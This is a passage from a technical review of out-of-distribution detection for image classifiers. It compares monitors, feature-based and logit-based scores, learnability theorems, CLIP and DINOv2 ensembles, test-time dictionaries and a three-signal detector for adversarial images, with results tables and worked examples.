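| Monitors | Pictures rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
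| Flight | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Model | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Flight and model | 27.7% | 37% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected 40.8% of pictures at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors, so catching 48% is only a small improvement. The image monitor alone does hardly better than chance. Adding it to the other two catches more errors but leaves the error rate among accepted pictures almost unchanged. Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate totals. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected pictures at random would show much the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

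The results were different on corrupted test pictures. With the strongest random noise, the network misclassified 81.6% of pictures. The model monitor caught only 6% of these errors while rejecting 13% of all pictures, which is worse than rejecting 13% at random. The image monitor rejected every picture. This supports the case for detecting unfamiliar pictures directly, since a monitor that depends on the network's outputs may fail when the network does.

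The image monitor was less useful in milder conditions. With the weakest noise, it again rejected nearly every picture, although the network still classified about 68% of them correctly. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. It therefore works more by shutting the system off in certain conditions than by filtering out individual errors. Dario and colleagues consider that acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice, but a builder would need to know how rare before relying on the monitor.

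## Errors the detector inherits from the classifier

Li and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors measure the wrong quantity because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. Feature-based detectors measure an image's distance from the training images in feature space, and logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the label is. Neither quantity is the probability that the image comes from outside the training distribution, and in their view no new scoring formula will fix that.

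### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and tested it on dogs. Separating cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Detectors that use logits can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

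Networks with two or three classes are extreme cases because they need few features. A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has to learn many more, so Li and colleagues also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell ID features from OOD features. A real detector doesn't get OOD examples to train on, so the oracle's result is an estimate of the best that any detector could do with those features. Even the oracle made errors on hard datasets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures of classes outside the 1,000, taken from the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

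The term "irreducible error" is too strong for the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC. A linear oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, while nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance can follow curved ones. The oracle also used only the final features, and earlier layers may still contain the missing information.

### Finding the directions that matter

Even if the features do contain the difference, it may be hard to find. Suppose a network has 500 features that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and pictures of foxes differ from the known classes by 3 on two of those features. The squared distance of a known picture from its class mean averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. For fox pictures the average is 518, well within the normal range. If the distance were calculated from only the two relevant features, known pictures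 would average 2, with a standard deviation of 2, and fox pictures would average 20.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on the four ImageNet networks. They pooled ID and OOD features, found the main directions of variation, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. On the two transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

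Choosing the right directions requires OOD pictures, and the right ones differ between OOD datasets. On the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only ID pictures, but on the transformers they were hardly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse.

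### Doubtful labels and unknown objects

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a dog with a tennis ball. Networks tend to be unsure about these pictures, although they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only such pictures with ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. The networks were as confident about OOD pictures of striped textures as about ID pictures, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 of MSP was 66.5%. MSP can still estimate $r$ in the SCOD rule, but not the likelihood ratio $g$.

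Combining several classifiers trained on the same data doesn't solve the problem either. Such ensembles, and Bayesian methods that consider many plausible settings of the weights, measure how much the versions disagree. This disagreement reflects a shortage of ID data rather than the presence of an unknown class, so it shrinks as training data is added, even on pictures of unknown classes. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and found that detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching the result of a single network.

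### What ID pictures alone can guarantee

The experiments concern particular networks and scores, but there are also theorems about every algorithm that learns only from ID pictures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a set of possible situations $D$, each with its own ID distribution, OOD distribution and share of OOD pictures. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

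$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

in every one of these situations. Here $S$ is a set of $n$ labelled ID pictures, $H$ contains the functions that the algorithm can choose from, and $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of $h$ on the mixture of ID and OOD pictures. Each $h$ either labels a picture or rejects it. With enough ID data, the algorithm must come as close as desired to the best function in $H$, whatever the OOD pictures turn out to be.

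If every situation is possible, detection is not learnable unless all the functions in $H$ accept and reject the same pictures. One obstacle is overlap between the ID and OOD distributions. Suppose one kind of blurred picture makes up 20% of ID pictures and 30% of OOD pictures. If 10% of all pictures are OOD, accepting the blurred ones causes errors on 3% of all pictures, and rejecting them causes errors on 18%. If 60% are OOD, accepting them causes errors on 18%, and rejecting them causes errors on 8%. Accepting is better in the first case and rejecting is better in the second, but the ID training data are the same in both.

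Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For every input, $H$ contains a function that rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a function in $H$ can accept.
- $H$ has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

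Ordinary classification is normally learnable when the VC dimension is finite, as it generally is for neural networks of a fixed size. For fully connected networks, including those scored with MSP, ODIN's softmax or energy, a large enough network can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs that don't overlap with the in-distribution ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because a CIFAR picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different pictures.

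### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable with a suitable $H$ if there is a gap between the ID and OOD images. If the inputs also lie in a closed and bounded region and the ID classes are themselves learnable, the nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible result as the training data grow. Fang and colleagues leave near-OOD detection as an open question.

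Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax uniform learnability, which requires a single number of training pictures to be enough for every situation. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may need more pictures in some situations than in others, with no upper limit, as long as it eventually stops. They assume a perfect detector exists and leave out labelling the ID pictures.

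| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap between ID and OOD | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of ID or OOD pictures changes gradually | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the ID pictures have a density | Yes | No, even if the region is bounded |

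The counterexample in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Each detector in it accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The rejected number cannot be learned from ID examples, so infinitely many answers fit any training set. If a share $\alpha$ of pictures is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every situation without overlap. When 5% of pictures are OOD, this bound is 4.75%, while a system that accepts everything has an error rate of 5%.

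For the second row, if the gap is larger than $\tau$, the detector simply accepts any picture within $\tau$ of a training picture. It never accepts an OOD picture, and it rejects fewer ID pictures as the training set grows, but covering the whole ID region may take an enormous training set. Suppose the region fits inside a cube with sides of length $10\tau$. A simple way to guarantee full coverage is to divide the cube into cells so small that any two points in a cell are within $\tau$ of each other, and to have a training picture in every cell that contains part of the ID region. The cube has about 200 cells in two dimensions and about $10^{15}$ in ten. Real pictures occupy only a small part of such a space, which is probably one reason nearest neighbours work as well as they do.

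The third row covers some near-OOD cases. The ID and OOD regions may touch, but if the OOD density changes only gradually, few OOD images can lie very close to an ID image.

All these results depend on the feature space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats may be far apart in one network's features, but they overlapped in the features of the network that classifies aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A theorem that assumes a gap does not apply to those features, however many pictures of cats the builder collects.

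### Theorem 3 and the limits of these results

Theorem 3 of Franc and colleagues, which the second section gave in outline, extends the impossibility result to SCOD. They call a set of classifier and selector pairs learnable if, for any tolerances $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\delta$, some number of ID pictures is enough to find a pair $(h_m, c_m)$ that satisfies

$$R(h_m, c_m) - R(h^*, c^*) \le \epsilon_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{tpr}(c_m) \ge \text{tpr}_{\min} - \epsilon_2$$

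with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $R$ is the SCOD risk and $(h^*, c^*)$ is an optimal pair. The required number may depend on the tolerances but not on the ID distribution, the OOD distribution or the share of OOD pictures. No set with two different selectors is learnable in this sense.

These theorems describe the worst case. A detector can still work well on the pictures a particular system receives, and a builder can prove guarantees under narrower assumptions. The theorems also do not cover algorithms that learn from OOD pictures, such as POSCOD.

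In the dog experiment, the features lacked information that a better network could supply. The theorems describe a different problem that remains even with perfect features, because in-distribution pictures alone don't show which differences from the training data should count. A detector can therefore benefit from outside knowledge about how classes of objects tend to differ.

### Why a density model is not enough

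A builder could train a separate generative model to estimate $p_I(x)$, the probability density of ID pictures, and reject pictures with a low density. This avoids the classifier's features but ignores the OOD density, which a likelihood ratio would include. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID and OOD values follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A perfect model of the ID data gives the highest scores to values near 0, so it rejects −2 as readily as 2, although −2 is much more likely to be ID. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far below zero gives lower values higher scores and reaches 0.921, the best possible AUROC.

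The same thing can happen with images. Li and colleagues modelled the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 as normal distributions, then replaced the measured covariance step by step with a trivial one. With each step, the model fitted the in-distribution data less well, but detection on ImageNet-OOD improved. They also tested the denoising error of a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, as a detection score. The score worked fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, which the transformer could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

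### Features from a second network

A general-purpose network trained on a large and varied collection of pictures is more likely to learn features that separate dogs from cats. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared six such networks without fine-tuning, using ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The best was DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. With a nearest-neighbour score, its average FPR95 was 29.3% on iNaturalist, textures and two collections of scenes, and 8.9% on ImageNet-O and NINCO, which are supposed to be harder. The corresponding figures for SigCLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, were 54.2% and 77.2%.

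The nearest-neighbour score from the section on features had an FPR95 of 54.0% with a ResNet-50 classifier, so using DINOv2's features instead cut the misses on the first group of datasets by nearly half. But ASH-B had an FPR95 of 22.7% on a similar group using the ResNet-50 alone, so the main argument for adding a second network is its performance on the harder images.

Surprisingly, the harder datasets had the lower FPR95. ImageNet-O consists of pictures that misled a ResNet-50, and they may not be difficult for a network trained differently. DINOv2's pretraining data may also have included pictures of the same classes.

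Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, and detection got worse on three of the first four datasets. This fits the objection that training on a fixed list of classes can weaken features that aren't needed to tell those classes apart. A builder who adds a second network should therefore first test it without fine-tuning.

The second network has to process every picture, which can double the computation. A detector that compares each picture with all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures needs about 3.9 gigabytes to store 768 features per training picture.

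### Combining the classifier with CLIP

Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, keep the classifier's evidence and add two further opinions from CLIP. One comes from a new linear layer trained on CLIP's frozen image features. The other, called zero-shot classification, needs no training on the ID pictures. CLIP compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and turns the similarities into probabilities. The method averages the three sets of probabilities:

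$$p_k = \frac{1}{3}\left(p_k^{\text{classifier}} + p_k^{\text{linear}} + p_k^{\text{zero-shot}}\right)$$

The label is the class with the highest average probability across the three classifiers, and the detection score is either that probability (the MSP) or the negative entropy of the averages. The classifier gave "truck" a probability of 92.6% for the aeroplane from the first section. If the two CLIP classifiers gave "truck" 60% and 35%, the average would be 62.5%, and an MSP threshold of 0.9 would reject the picture.

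The table gives AUROCs with MSP as the score. The classifier is a ResNet-18, and all the OOD datasets except iNaturalist are near-OOD.

| ID pictures | OOD pictures | ResNet-18 | CLIP, linear layer | CLIP, zero-shot | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.832 | 0.799 | 0.740 | 0.843 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.751 | 0.822 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
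| Satellite pictures | Other types of land | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.725 | 0.943 |
| Textures | Other textures | 0.715 | 0.807 | 0.596 | 0.777 |

On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than any of its three parts, so their errors must differ. On satellite pictures and textures, zero-shot CLIP did badly, and the linear layer alone was better than the combination. A second network helps less on pictures unlike those it was trained on, and a weak part can reduce the benefit when all parts have equal weight.

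A detector without a second network can also do as well as the ensemble. On ImageNet, SCALE had earlier reached AUROCs of 0.814 on near-OOD images and 0.965 on far-OOD ones with a ResNet-50 alone. The ensemble, scored with entropy, reached 0.763 and 0.935 with a medium-sized CLIP network, and 0.817 and 0.952 with a larger one. It also has to run both networks, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit systems with limited computing power.

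The stronger argument for the ensemble is accuracy. With the larger CLIP network, it labelled 83.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ResNet-50. When the test included shifted pictures of known classes, the ensemble's accuracy was 74.3% and the ResNet-50's was 54.4%. A builder gets this benefit only by replacing the original classifier with the ensemble. If the classifier's label has to stay, the ensemble can still supply a detection score.

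### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

Tests of a second network are hard to interpret if its pretraining images included the supposedly unknown classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC than others of almost the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on its images.

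Such prior exposure can be an advantage, for example when a system for cats and dogs is likely to receive foxes and the second network has seen many of them. But testing with foxes then gives little evidence of how the system handles objects that neither network has seen, such as a new product or a rare disease. The builder should also test with pictures of such objects, for example from a specialised field or taken after the second network was trained.

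Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but they don't think larger models will remove the underlying problem. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an FPR95 of 77.4% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network. Even with that DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect. The best real detector did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference was again due to irrelevant directions. A second network can therefore supply missing information, but the detector still has to find the relevant part.

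### Collecting unknown pictures during use

Li and colleagues consider an extra class for "anything else" the most natural solution, but it works only if the training examples resemble the unknown pictures that arrive later. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes.

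Pictures that arrive during use are more likely to be representative. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, use them without any further training. The detector keeps a dictionary of features from the most suspicious pictures it has received and compares each new picture with both the training pictures and this dictionary:

$$s(x) = \cos\left(e, e^{\text{ID}}_{(k)}\right) - \cos\left(e, e^{\text{OOD}}_{(m)}\right)$$

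The first term is the $k$-th highest cosine similarity to stored in-distribution features, and the second is the $m$-th highest similarity to the dictionary. The builder initially fills the dictionary with crops of training pictures on which the classifier has low confidence. When the dictionary is full, a more suspicious picture replaces the least suspicious one.

Suppose a cat has a similarity of 0.85 to the training pictures and a fox has 0.80. If the dictionary contains foxes, their similarities to the dictionary might be 0.50 for the cat and 0.95 for the fox. Subtracting these gives scores of 0.35 and −0.15, so the difference between the cat and the fox grows from 0.05 to 0.50.

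The next table compares FPR95 with nearest neighbours, ViM and TULIP, another method that adjusts its scores during use.

| ID dataset and OOD group | Nearest neighbours | ViM | TULIP | OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 34.0% | 44.8% | 33.8% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 24.3% | 25.1% | 24.4% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 61.2% | 62.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 53.7% | 50.7% | 58.2% | 24.7% |
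| ImageNet-200, near | 60.2% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 27.3% | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.9% |

The method more than halved the misses on far-OOD pictures for CIFAR-100, but it made little difference on near-OOD pictures. This is expected, because the method uses the classifier's own features to decide which pictures are suspicious. If the classifier gives dogs the features of cats, few dogs enter the dictionary, and the dictionary can't help detect the next dog.

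The benefit also depends on how common unknown pictures are. In the earlier example with 50 OOD pictures among 10,000, only 30 of the 528 rejected pictures were OOD. A dictionary filled with those rejections would contain mostly unusual pictures of known classes, and similar known pictures would get lower scores. The dictionary needs little extra computation, but it makes a picture's score depend on what the system received earlier. A threshold set in advance to accept 95% of ID pictures may therefore no longer do so, and the builder has to keep checking it.

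### Pictures altered to mislead the classifier

An adversarial attack makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. The picture still shows a known class, but its label is wrong, so the pipeline should reject it. A detector that uses a single quantity from the classifier will miss the attack if that quantity stays in its normal range. *TriScore* (October 2026) addresses this by combining three signals from the same frozen classifier:

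- Energy, after subtracting each class's average logit on ID pictures.
- Boundary fragility, which measures how easily a small change in the features would alter the label.
- Inconsistency, which measures how much the class probabilities change when the detector mirrors the picture or crops it slightly.

For boundary fragility, the detector computes the margin $\Delta$ between the highest logit and the average of the next four, and the gradient $v$ of that margin with respect to late features. The squared distance to the point where the margin disappears is roughly

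$$d^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

With a margin of 3, the squared ratio of margin to gradient length is 2.25 for a gradient of length 2 and 0.25 for one of length 6. The second label is much more fragile, although the margins are equal.

The detector measures each signal in standard deviations from its in-distribution average, with higher values meaning more suspicious, and gives more weight to signals that exceed their usual range. Suppose the three signals have values of 0.5, 3.0 and 0.2, and the upper limits of their usual ranges are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5. Only the second signal, fragility, exceeds its limit, so it gets 97% of the weight and the combined score is 2.92. A plain average would be 1.23, a much weaker warning.

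*TriScore* compares the method with 15 other post-hoc detectors on ten kinds of attack. The table gives average AUROCs for separating attacked pictures from clean ones.

| Network | Energy | MSP | Nearest neighbours | Best of the 15 | Three signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.546 | 0.596 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.621 |
| RegNet | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.589 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.596 | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.631 |
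| Swin-T | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.592 | 0.654 | 0.659 |

The combination was best on all four networks, but only by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points. An AUROC of 0.62 still means that 38% of pairs are ranked in the wrong order. The combination's main advantage is consistency, because the best of the other detectors changed from network to network. On ordinary OOD pictures, seven of the 15 detectors had a higher average AUROC than the combination. It also needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per picture. All the detectors tested used the same frozen classifier, so it is unclear whether a second network would have done better.

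The attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they targeted only the classifier. *TriScore* reports that the method is not robust to an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it too. Images designed to evade the combined score also often evaded MSP and energy, which the attacker had not targeted. If someone has a reason to deceive the system, its builder should test it against attacks on the classifier and detector together.
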